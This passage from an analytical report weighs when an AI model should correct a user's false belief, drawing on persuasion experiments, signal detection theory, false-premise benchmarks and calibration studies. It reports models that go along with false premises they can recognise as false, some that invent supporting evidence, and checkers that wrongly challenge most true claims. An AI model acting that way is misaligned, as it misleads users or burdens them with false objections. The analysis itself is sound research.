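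*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on AI. Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a language model argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Some participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against it. After such an experience, participants agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

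As a rough estimate, suppose the assistant will later catch five real errors, each of which would waste 10 minutes of the user's time if left uncorrected. If the user is 12 percentage points less likely to accept each correction, the expected loss is 6 minutes in total. This is slightly too high, because a sceptical user is also less likely to be misled by the assistant's later mistakes.

But people only become sceptical if they notice the false alarm, and often they don't. Jones and colleagues compared a model that had been right about four questions in a row with one that had been wrong about all four. When participants saw the correct answer after each question, the reliable model then talked 67% of them out of a right answer, and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

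Two of the harms in W therefore partly exclude each other. A user who recognizes that a correction is wrong keeps the true belief but trusts later warnings less, while one who accepts it loses the belief but goes on trusting the assistant. Some people will suffer both harms, for instance if they discover the error a week later, but adding the two together for everyone makes W too large.

### Why silence might be worse

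The more a user relies on a belief, the more harm an assistant can do by leaving it uncorrected when it is false, or by "correcting" it when it is true. Suppose someone requesting a literature review mentions a date that they plan to include. If the date is wrong, silence may leave the error in the review, but a mistaken correction of a right date would introduce one in the same sentence. Reliance alone therefore doesn't justify a lower or higher confidence threshold for correcting the user.

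Users can also take silence as agreement. David Lewis observed in 1979 that when a speaker takes something for granted and nobody objects, the conversation usually continues as if everyone accepted it. A user who gets back a polished paragraph that still dates the launch to 2008 may reasonably think the assistant has no problem with the date.

How reasonable it is to take an assistant's silence as approval depends on what the user expects. Silence doesn't mean much if the assistant never corrects anyone, but if it regularly points out mistakes, users will start to take its silence as approval. A developer who makes an assistant correct more often should therefore expect M, the harm from each missed correction, to rise.

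### Does discussing a false belief entrench it?

The main evidence that silence makes matters worse comes from *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, which reports three preregistered studies with GPT-4o. Participants rated ten common misconceptions about money, such as the belief that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy, from -100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The researchers then picked the one each person believed most strongly.

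The second study recruited 785 people and kept 721 for the analysis. It compared four conditions.

| What participants did | Number analysed | Change in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Share who moved at least 5 points further into the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with a chatbot told to change their mind | 144 | -49 points | about 8% |
| Discussed the belief with a neutral chatbot | 198 | +2 points (not significant) | 27.6% |
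| Wrote down their reasons for the belief | 191 | +1 point (not significant) | 19.6% |
| Did an unrelated task | 188 | – | 10.8% |

Participants' belief in the misconception started at about 56 on average, and the correction lowered it by 49 points, most of the way to neutral. The neutral chatbot's result is worrying because more than a quarter of the people who talked with it came away believing the misconception more strongly.

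However, average belief in that group barely moved compared with the unrelated task. If more people became surer but the average stayed the same, others must have become less sure by about as much, so the neutral chatbot seems to have spread people's beliefs out. That raises M only if the harm grows faster than the belief does. This may well be true of money, since a person who becomes certain may put all their savings into one stock, but it's less plausible for a launch date.

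The neutral chatbot also differed from an assistant that silently formats a literature review, because the researchers told it to find out why the user held the belief without pushing them in any direction. The misconception was therefore the whole subject of the conversation. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about these statements directly, it took inconsistent positions and endorsed several of the misconceptions on average, so some participants may have talked with a chatbot that agreed with them.

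The comparison between the two chatbots also has problems. Only the correcting chatbot had a conversation of several turns, so the discussions differed in length as well as purpose. The researchers also excluded people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the correcting chatbot's group. This left 76% of that group, compared with at least 95% of the others. People who wander off topic may also be harder to persuade. This wouldn't eliminate a 49-point effect, but the true figure could be smaller.

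The third study, which recruited 477 people and analysed data from 289, suggests that how the chatbot explains also matters. Arguments pitched at a participant's own level of financial knowledge reduced the misconception by 54 points, compared with about 26 for arguments pitched well below it. Participants found the simpler arguments less convincing and the chatbot less competent when it used them. More advanced arguments worked about as well as matched ones.

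### How long a correction lasts

A missed correction is a bigger loss if the correction would have lasted. In the first financial study, which analysed 239 people, belief in the misconception fell by 30 points more than belief in neutral statements such as "cats are better pets than dogs". The change remained ten days later, although only 41% of participants came back. An earlier experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months.

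Corrections also reduce belief in conspiracy theories that have only just appeared. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments on theories that arose after two shootings, the one that wounded Donald Trump in 2024 and the one that killed Charlie Kirk in 2025. Talking with a model that argued against a participant's theory lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100, compared with talking about something irrelevant. The dialogue beat a static list of information by 5.6 points in one experiment and 6.5 in the other, so the list lowered belief by only about 1 point.

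Most unprompted corrections are more like the list than a long conversation, so an assistant shouldn't expect one line about a false belief to work as well as a long conversation would, at least when the user cares about the belief. One line may be enough to correct the launch date of a car, since few people are attached to that.

Correcting one false belief doesn't seem to help people spot the next one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fabricated, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to correct their mistakes, and then judged new items alone.

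The chatbot changed participants' minds in 81% of the conversations where they started out wrong, and accuracy on the items they discussed rose by 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because participants missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

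Rani and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without AI, so some of the decline may be due to boredom or tiredness. Their results do suggest that we shouldn't count teaching people to judge claims as an added benefit of a correction. A correction fixes one belief, and the user will probably keep making mistakes about as often as before.

### Do wrong corrections persuade as well as right ones?

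A language model told to mislead people can be about as persuasive as one told to correct them. In the second study by Costello and colleagues, standard GPT-4o lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 11.9 points when it argued for it. Newer models changed belief more. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered it by 17 points and raised it by 23, while Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by 25 and raised it by 16.

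True corrections had some advantages. In the first study, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. With the newer models, people also became much less willing to post in favour of a theory after hearing the case against it, but only slightly more willing, if at all, after hearing the case for it. Missed corrections are therefore somewhat worse, because a right correction may also stop a user from spreading the error. This may not apply as much to ordinary errors, such as a wrong launch date, because they don't carry the embarrassment that publicly supporting a conspiracy theory can.

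Relative to the room for change, Claude moved quiz participants more when it argued for the right answers than when it argued for the wrong ones. Participants who worked alone got 70.2% of answers right. When Claude argued for the right answers, accuracy rose by 12.2 points, or 41% of the 29.8 points that people would otherwise have got wrong. When it argued for the wrong answers, accuracy fell by 15.1 points, which is a larger change but only 22% of the 70.2 points they would otherwise have got right.

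These percentages are rough estimates of a and b in the previous section's formula. With k = 0, the formula gives the thresholds below. The figures from Jones and colleagues are the shares of participants who switched to the model's answer.

| Experiment | False beliefs changed (a) | True beliefs changed (b) | Threshold if W = M | Threshold if W = 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz (Liu and colleagues) | 41% | 22% | 0.34 | 0.61 |
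| DeepSeek v3, quiz (Liu and colleagues) | 34% | 23% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, confident participants (Jones and colleagues) | 78% | 63% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.5, unsure participants (Jones and colleagues) | 76% | 82% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Bare hints, no reasons given (Jones and colleagues) | 25% | 32% | 0.56 | 0.79 |

If right and wrong corrections were equally persuasive, the thresholds would be 0.5 and 0.75. The thresholds in the first three rows are lower because people resisted falsehoods more than truths. Jones and colleagues suggest that people need some knowledge of a subject to catch a false argument, which would explain why this difference disappeared when participants were unsure. It also disappeared for bare hints, which gave people no argument to find fault with. Some of these differences, including those in the last three rows, are small enough to be due to chance.

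A typical unprompted correction is a sentence or two, so it falls between a hint and a conversation. With the last section's figures (M = 10 minutes, W = 30 and k = 1), the hints in the bottom row give a threshold of 0.88, compared with 0.775 for a correction that everyone believes. Most of the increase comes from the fixed loss k. The conversations with confident participants suggest that giving a reason makes right corrections more persuasive than wrong ones. If so, the assistant should usually include a reason.

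All these experiments share a weakness. Their models deliberately argued for something false, whereas an assistant that wrongly corrects a user does so by mistake. It may push less hard than a model told to persuade, and it won't invent evidence on purpose. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points, while its ability to lower belief hardly changed.

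But that instruction can't protect users when the assistant is honestly mistaken. It worked because GPT-4o could mostly tell which claims were true, whereas an assistant that wrongly corrects a user has misjudged which claim is true. Developers also can't count on users to catch the mistake, especially users who were unsure to begin with. The main safeguard is the assistant's own estimate of how likely the user is to be wrong.

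For ordinary facts, W could reasonably be from about one to three times M. A wrongful correction can make people undo correct work and somewhat reduce their trust in the assistant, and the doing/allowing argument adds a little to W in some cases. That puts the threshold between a half and three quarters, or slightly higher if the remark is short and easy to ignore. This evidence doesn't support the ninefold difference that a 90% threshold implies when k is negligible.

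## How often assistants miss errors and how often they object to truths

An assistant that keeps to a confidence threshold of at least 50% should be right in most of its corrections. To check whether real assistants are, we need to know both how often they let false claims pass and how often they object to true ones. The rate of missed errors alone can be very misleading.

Wang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash decide whether questions about cancer contained a false assumption before it answered them. Without sources to consult, the model objected to 92% of the questions that contained one and 95% of those that didn't, so the 92% isn't evidence that it could tell them apart.

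### Skill and willingness

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separates the ability to tell true from false from the willingness to object. It starts from two rates:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of false claims that the assistant objects to. The rest are missed corrections.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of true claims that it objects to. These are wrongful corrections.

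Suppose the assistant finds each claim suspicious to some degree and objects when its suspicion passes a cut-off. False claims look more suspicious on average, but some true claims look more suspicious than some false ones. The usual version of the theory assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of the same width, one for true claims and one for false claims.

Skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, called d-prime (d′). Willingness is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, called the criterion (c). A negative c means that the assistant objects readily, and a positive one that it holds back. Both follow from the two rates:

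d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An assistant that catches 84% of false claims and objects to 16% of true ones has d′ = 2 and c = 0. An assistant with the same skill that objects less often might catch 50% of false claims and object to only 2% of true ones, which gives c = 1. Gemini's 92% and 95% give a d′ of about −0.2, which is no better than guessing.

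A developer can often change the criterion with one line of instructions. Raising d′ is harder, because the model has to know more or check better. A test made up entirely of false claims can't distinguish a change in the criterion from a change in d′.

### Missed corrections in routine tasks

The Tesla request in the literature review came from such a test. Chen and colleagues had a language model write 300 false premises on subjects from politics to linguistics, then reviewed each one by hand. They gave eight models each premise, both on its own and inside up to ten routine requests. These requests combined a background ("I'm drafting something for work"), a format or length, and an instruction that discouraged extra remarks.

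| Model | Corrected the premise on its own | Of those, went along with it in at least one routine request | Went along with it in a single combined request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 90% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 83% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 47% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 46% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 31% | 4% |
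| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 19% | 4% |

The headline figures, in the third column, make the problem look about as bad as it can. A model that accepted false premises at random 30% of the time would accept 97% of them at least once in ten tries. The last column comes from a separate experiment on six of the models and is closer to what a user would see in a single request. In that experiment, GPT-5.1 still wrote up a false premise as fact about three times in ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about once in 25.

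Adding only a background to the bare premise changed compliance by just 0.4 percentage points on average, while a length limit raised it by 9 points and a hint to leave out extra remarks raised it by 10. With that hint in place, Gemini went along with 29% of premises under a 50-word limit, 40% under a 3,000-word limit and 15% with no limit. So, at least for Gemini, the limit doesn't seem to work by leaving no room for a correction.

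When the request also said there was "no need to verify the basics", Gemini's figure rose from 29% to 84% and GPT-5.1's from 18% to 61%. It's less clear that this is a failure, because the user has partly waived the check, though probably without suspecting that the basics are wrong.

These models had the knowledge, since they corrected at least 80% of the premises when they had no other task. Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-9B assigned the false words about the same probability with and without the task around them. They conclude that the model detects the error but fails to act on it, which in the terms above means that the task shifts the criterion without changing d′.

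That is plausible, but the test had no true premises, so nobody can calculate d′ from it. The lack of true premises also makes it hard to judge the proposed fix, which pushes the model's internal activity in a "correcting" direction. The fix raised the correction rate from 0% to 58% on 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B had not corrected before, but the model's score on a reasoning test fell from 78% to 61%. Some of the extra corrections may occur because the model now objects to everything.

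Models can also reinforce false claims that they identify as false when asked directly. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) collected questions, such as how far from a 5G tower one should live, that assume widespread and harmful falsehoods. Llama 3.1 70B was right 82% of the time when asked directly whether such claims were true, but it reinforced the falsehood in 57% of its replies to questions that assumed it. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models tested, reinforced it in 26%.

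Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 replies in which two open models had supported a false claim. In 57% of cases, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In about 12% of the failures, the model invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or a report.

Assistants also miss errors because they lack skill. Guo and colleagues found that models handled false premises worse when they were less sure about the claim, and that most models reinforced more than 70% of the falsehoods that had appeared in 2025, after the models' training data ended. These models apparently go along with a claim when they don't know whether it is true.

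Specialist subjects are harder still. *Cancer-Myth* (2026) tests models on 585 expert-verified questions about cancer that contain false presuppositions. None of the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43% of them. In the study's first version, in 2025, no model tested corrected more than 30%. The questions were designed to trip models up, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models miss a typical patient's mistake.

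### Methods that catch more errors also reject more truths

Wang and colleagues compared most of the many methods developers have tried for making models catch false presuppositions. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models on four sets of questions: real search queries, posts from a Reddit forum, questions generated from a database of facts, and cancer questions. Each set contained flawed and sound questions. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 5, and a reply to a sound question earned a 5 only if it simply answered the question.

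In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also challenged more true ones. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, without outside evidence. The d′ values are calculated from the two rates.

| Method | Flawed questions corrected | Sound questions challenged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer the question | 29% | 0% | at least 1.3 |
| Instruct the model to point out errors | 54% | 27% | 0.7 |
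| List the presuppositions and fact-check each | 57% | 32% | 0.6 |
| Tune the prompt on flawed questions only | 97% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Tune the prompt on flawed and sound questions | 50% | 3% | 1.9 |
| Decide first whether there is a false assumption | 92% | 95% | −0.2 |

(With 100 sound questions, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is why the top d′ is a minimum.)

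Telling Gemini to look for errors made it more likely to object, but no better, and possibly worse, at distinguishing flawed questions from sound ones. Retraining could be worse than prompting. After the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on flawed questions mixed with some ordinary ones, it caught 89% of the flawed cancer questions but also challenged every sound one.

Tuning the prompt on both flawed and sound questions stands out because it caught many more errors than plain answering while wrongly challenging 3% of sound questions. *Cancer-Myth* also tested tuned prompts, which could reach 80% accuracy on flawed questions but then misjudged 41% of sound ones.

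To find the source of the errors, Wang and colleagues gave the models the correct list of presuppositions and asked only whether each was true. The models rejected nearly all the false ones, but usually rejected most of the true ones too. The best result came from Gemini with web search on the database questions, where it rejected 281 of 300 false presuppositions and accepted 229 of 300 true ones.

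More evidence and more reasoning didn't reliably help. When Gemini got four retrieved passages and reasoned at length, it accepted only 159 of the 300 true presuppositions. The researchers attribute this to models rejecting claims they can't verify. Rejecting unverified claims is reasonable when deciding what to print, but an assistant that can't confirm a user's claim has no grounds for calling it false.

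Reasoning can also reduce both kinds of error. Sathyanathan and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, using about 13,000 claims. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 83% on true claims and from 72% to 73% on false ones, which suggests it got better at telling them apart. The small model Qwen 3 8B rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones, so much of its improvement came from disagreeing more often.

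### How many objections would be right

Gemini caught 281 of the 300 false presuppositions, a hit rate of 94%, and rejected 71 true ones, a false-alarm rate of 24%. These figures are less reassuring than they sound because half of the presuppositions in the test were false, whereas Wang and colleagues' base rate for real chatbot questions was only about 13%.

In 1,000 such questions, about 130 would contain a false presupposition and 870 would not. Gemini would object to 122 of the flawed questions and 206 of the sound ones, so only 37% of its objections (122 of 328) would be correct. On the cancer questions, Gemini rejected 96 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. If 13% of those questions contained a false presupposition, 17% of its objections would be correct.

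If a wrongful correction is as bad as a missed one, this checker does more harm than an assistant that never corrects anyone. The checker makes 214 errors per 1,000 questions, while the silent assistant makes 130.

Part of the problem is that the cut-off is in the wrong place. The two rates give d′ = 2.24 and c = −0.4, so Gemini objects too readily for a world in which most claims are true. With p for the base rate and no fixed cost of correcting, the best position for the cut-off is

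c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (W / M)] / d′.

This is the earlier threshold, W / (M + W), translated into a position for the cut-off. For p = 0.13 and W = M, the best c is 0.85. Keeping Gemini's skill fixed and moving only the cut-off gives these results per 1,000 questions:

| Cut-off | Right corrections | Missed corrections | Wrongful corrections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never object | 0 | 130 | 0 | – |
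| As measured | 122 | 8 | 206 | 37% |
| Best if W = M | 79 | 51 | 21 | 79% |
| Best if W = 3M | 54 | 76 | 6 | 90% |

If missing an error is as bad as objecting to a truth, the best cut-off lowers the share of false claims the checker catches from 94% to 61%, and the share of true claims it objects to from 24% to 2.4%. Its total mistakes fall from 214 to 72, although it is no better at telling true claims from false ones. But it does much worse on any test that contains only false claims. An assistant that misses two errors in five may be sycophantic, or it may sensibly be objecting less often because its ability to detect errors is limited.

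An assistant that is worse at telling false presuppositions from true ones gains little by speaking up. The cancer figures give a d′ of about 1.3. At that level, if missed errors and wrong objections count equally, an assistant using the best cut-off would catch only 19% of false presuppositions and make about 10 fewer errors per 1,000 questions than if it stayed silent.

These calculations extrapolate a whole curve from one measured point. They assume that the model has a graded score for how likely a claim is to be false, that a developer can read this score, and that its distributions for true and false claims are bell curves of equal width. Gemini answered only "true" or "false", so a developer would need to get a usable probability from it before moving its cut-off.

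### Full replies do much better

The 37% figure is for a fact-checking step, which must give a verdict on a sentence on its own. A chatbot usually answers the question and objects if something seems wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested this. When Gemini 3 Flash answered directly with web search, it rarely challenged a sound question.

| Source of the questions | Flawed questions corrected | Sound questions challenged | Precision at a 13% base rate |
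|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 71% | under 0.5% | over 95% |
| Search queries | 84% | 1% at most | over 90% |
| Generated from a database | 89% | 9% | 60% |
| Cancer questions | 30% | 0% | at least 60% |

On the Reddit posts, which are probably the closest of the four to questions people ask out of ordinary curiosity, missed errors are far more common than mistaken objections. Per 1,000 questions, Gemini would miss about 38 false presuppositions and wrongly challenge fewer than five true ones.

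The formula for the best cut-off can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad a wrongful correction would have to be, relative to a missed one, to justify a model's behaviour. Gemini's behaviour on the Reddit posts would be justified only if a wrongful correction were at least 3.5 times as bad as a missed one. That is slightly above the range of one to three that the evidence on error costs supports, so Gemini should probably object to these posts a little more often.

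On the database questions, Gemini acts as if a *missed* correction were almost six times as bad as a wrongful one. One of them asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe, and the questions with true premises are worded just as stiffly. Gemini may object to those because they are obscure and oddly phrased. Its objections would be better than never objecting if the two errors were equally bad, but not if a wrongful correction were three times as bad as a missed one.

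So the same model objects somewhat too rarely on one kind of question and far too often on another. Telling it to correct users more often would improve its responses to the Reddit posts but worsen its responses to the database questions. Prompts that developers tune on both flawed and sound questions seem more promising, but they don't work well everywhere either. On the database questions, such a prompt raised Gemini's hit rate from 89% to 94% but tripled its false alarm rate from 9% to 27%.

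Gemini 3 Flash also judged these replies, including its own. Three graduate students scored a sample of the replies, and the model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the students' scores agreed with one another. But the sample left out the cancer questions because scoring them requires medical expertise.

### Newer models

Today's stronger models should have a higher d′ because they know more. Their criterion is harder to predict because it depends on how each company trains its models. The best-known public test is BullshitBench v2, which asks models 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to Arena, which ranks AI models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than any other company's models.

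The differences between companies are large. petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model in May 2026. The model clearly pushed back on only 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39. It was released well after GPT-5.1, the model in the routine-task study, so some newer models still go along with false premises.

But every question in this test is nonsense, so it yields no false-alarm rate. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, points out that the score rewards a clear refusal to engage with the question, so it mixes the ability to spot nonsense with a style of reply. Claude's lead could reflect skill, willingness to object or a blunter manner. Separating these would take a matching set of sensible questions that sound just as strange.

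### The base rate is uncertain and varies

All the precision figures depend on a rough estimate that 13% of questions contain a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues left out questions that weren't in English or that they couldn't judge without special expertise. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone makes anything from about 8% to 21% plausible, and the fact-checker's precision runs from 26% to 51% over that range. Two annotators also disagreed on 15 of the 100 questions, which is more than the 13 that contained a false presupposition.

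The 13% is also a share of questions, not of presuppositions, and a question can have several. If an assistant checks three true presuppositions in a question, with an independent 24% chance of wrongly rejecting each, it will object to 56% of such questions. This may partly explain why the list-and-check methods did so badly.

Guo and colleagues estimated a far lower figure, with only 1 in 500 conversations in the same collection of chats having anything to do with misinformation. The two figures are compatible because Guo and colleagues counted only falsehoods that were both widespread and harmful, while most false presuppositions are one person's mistakes about a date or a name. But harmful myths are so rare that if an assistant looked only for them, with the hit and false-alarm rates of Gemini's full replies to the database questions, about 1 in 50 of its objections would be right.

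In medicine and law, the share of questions with a false presupposition may be well above 13%, since people who ask about these subjects often know little about them. If the share in some field were 40%, the fact-checker whose objections were right 37% of the time would be right 73% of the time, with no change to the model.

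## How likely it is that this user is wrong

The base rate applies to users in general, but to decide whether to mention the Model S date, the assistant needs q, the probability that this particular user is wrong about this claim. Estimating q requires both the probability the model assigns to the claim on its own and how much weight to give the user's belief in it.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

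Researchers mostly use three kinds of signal:

- Stated confidence: ask the model how likely it is, as a percentage, that Tesla launched the Model S in 2008.
- Token probabilities: a language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next one. Ask whether the date is right, and the probability it gives to "true" as the next token can serve as its confidence.
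- Agreement across samples: ask 20 times when Tesla launched the Model S. If 19 of the answers are 2012, the model's confidence in 2012 is 95%.

Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence. Token probabilities require access to the model's internals, which companies often withhold. Sampling takes 20 answers instead of one, but the question can leave out the user's date, so the date can't sway the model. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these signals aren't interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

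The best large models can give fairly good estimates of the probability that their answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including physical puzzles, arithmetic and the fifth word of a Harry Potter chapter. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that guessed among four options and stated 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

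Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence did help separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. But five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

Small open models do much worse, partly because of their training as assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after that training. The average gap between the models' token probabilities and their accuracy rose from about 6 percentage points before training to 22 afterwards in the usual chat format.

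The models also rated each of the four options separately, which is closer to judging a user's claim. Three of the four options were wrong, and the models often expressed high confidence in those. The assistants' stated percentages were off by 61 points on average, and the probability of "true" was off by 29.

The same team then showed the models identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models were 16 to 27 points more confident, depending on the method, when the answer was presented as their own, and better calibrated when it was presented as the user's. Sycophantic models would be expected to have more confidence in the user's answers. An assistant should therefore probably estimate whether the user's date is right before it drafts a correction, because it is likely to overrate whatever it has already written.

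A problem with token probabilities is that they depend on the surrounding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probabilities of fixed answers from five small open models in different contexts. The average was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the choice of context reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Stated confidence also barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, which matters here because users' mistakes are usually plausible.

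*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement across samples is a good estimate of accuracy for base models, which have only learned to predict text. When 70% of a base model's samples agree, the answer is right roughly 70% of the time. The paper suggests that if a base model can tell in advance what answer it will give, training removes overconfidence, because being less sure would improve the model's text predictions. Assistant training and step-by-step reasoning each spoiled this calibration. Today's assistants typically have both, so 20 matching answers may be the same mistake repeated.

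Confidence estimates are less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines agreement and stated confidence, and reports a calibration error of 18 points on familiar kinds of question and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training cut these errors to 10 and 18 points.

A developer can often correct a model's confidence scores if they are consistently too high or too low. If claims that the model rates 90% likely to be false turn out to be false 70% of the time, the system can treat a rating of 90% as 70%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high but still useful for ranking cases, so this kind of recalibration would work there. Recalibration can't help if confidence is unrelated to whether the model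 is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that on one narrow task, the stated confidence of five of six frontier models did not help predict whether they were correct. A developer therefore has to test whether confidence predicts correctness on the kind of claim that users make.

### Guessing is a different problem

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. This rate doesn't measure calibration, though it is easily mistaken for a measure that does, because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

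The hallucination rate doesn't involve any probabilities. A model would be perfectly calibrated but have a hallucination rate of 100% if it answered every question, said "20% sure" whenever it was guessing, and was right on a fifth of those guesses.

The rate also doesn't reflect how much a model knows. Suppose one model knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10. Its rate is 60%, yet 94% of the answers it gives are right. A second model knows 40 and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 60. Its rate is only 10%, but just 87% of its answers are right. In the same test, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. A high rate is still a concern when designing corrections, because a model that guesses readily may contradict a user based on a guess.

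### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose an assistant is right about 95% of true-or-false claims, and its users are right about 87%. The assistant's corrections may be right less than 95% of the time, because it only corrects users when it disagrees with them, and users agree with it on most of the claims it gets right.

If the two make their mistakes independently, then out of 10,000 claims:

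- the assistant is right and the user wrong about 0.95 × 0.13 × 10,000 = 1,235
- the user is right and the assistant wrong about 0.05 × 0.87 × 10,000 = 435
- they agree about the other 8,330, so there is nothing to correct.

The assistant is right in 1,235 of the 1,670 disagreements, or 74%. That is just short of the 75% it needs if a wrongful correction is three times as bad as a missed one.

If the same assistant is helping a specialist who is right 98% of the time, the two disagree only 680 times, and the assistant is right in 190 of those cases, or 28%. The assistant is as accurate as before, but if it corrected this user whenever they disagreed, it would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

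In general, if the assistant's accuracy is s and the user's is u, the probability that the assistant is right in a disagreement is

s(1 − u) / [s(1 − u) + (1 − s)u].

The assistant's odds of being right are 19 to 1, and the ordinary user's are about 6.7 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 2.8 to 1, or a probability of 74%.

The same formula works for a single claim if s is the assistant's calibrated confidence before it takes the user's opinion into account.

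| Assistant's confidence that the claim is false | Ordinary user (right 87% of the time) | Specialist (right 98% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 16% |
| 95% | 74% | 28% |
| 99% | 94% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The model must not count the user's opinion twice. If it has already lowered its confidence because the user seems sure, applying the formula lowers that confidence again, and the model will correct users too rarely. Asking the model about the claim in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the user avoids this.

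Errors often aren't independent, since the user and the assistant may have picked up the same myth. Suppose an ordinary user and the assistant share 300 errors across the 10,000 claims, instead of the 65 that independence implies. They agree on those 300, and the assistant is right in 1,000 of their 1,200 disagreements, or 83%. If a specialist and the assistant share 150 errors, the assistant is right in about 13% of their disagreements, down from 28% under independence. Shared errors don't produce disagreements, so the more accurate party is even more likely to be right when the two disagree.

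If the claim is a date rather than a true-or-false statement, the user and the assistant can give different dates and both be wrong. This raises the chance that the ordinary user is wrong only from 74% to 75%, but it means the assistant will sometimes replace one wrong date with another.

The relevant accuracy is that for the kind of claim in question, which can vary a lot even within one subject. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that AI models tested on climate science averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and 78.3% in Swahili. If we treat the questions as true-or-false and assume the user is right 87% of the time, the model would be right in 54% of disagreements in English but only 35% in Swahili. A single rule for when to object would therefore serve English speakers noticeably better than Swahili speakers.

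A developer would do even better to collect conversations in which the model and the user disagreed and check who was right, because recalibrating on all questions includes the easy ones that nobody gets wrong.

### What the user's word is worth

Users are more reliable about some subjects than others. Someone who says that their office has 14 people, or that their street became one-way on Monday, is almost certainly right, and the model has little evidence to the contrary. If an old web page lists a local library as open on Thursdays and the user says that it now closes that day, the user is probably the better source. Users are often the better source on today's news, too. When ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Maduro, it had less reason to trust its memory than the user's question.

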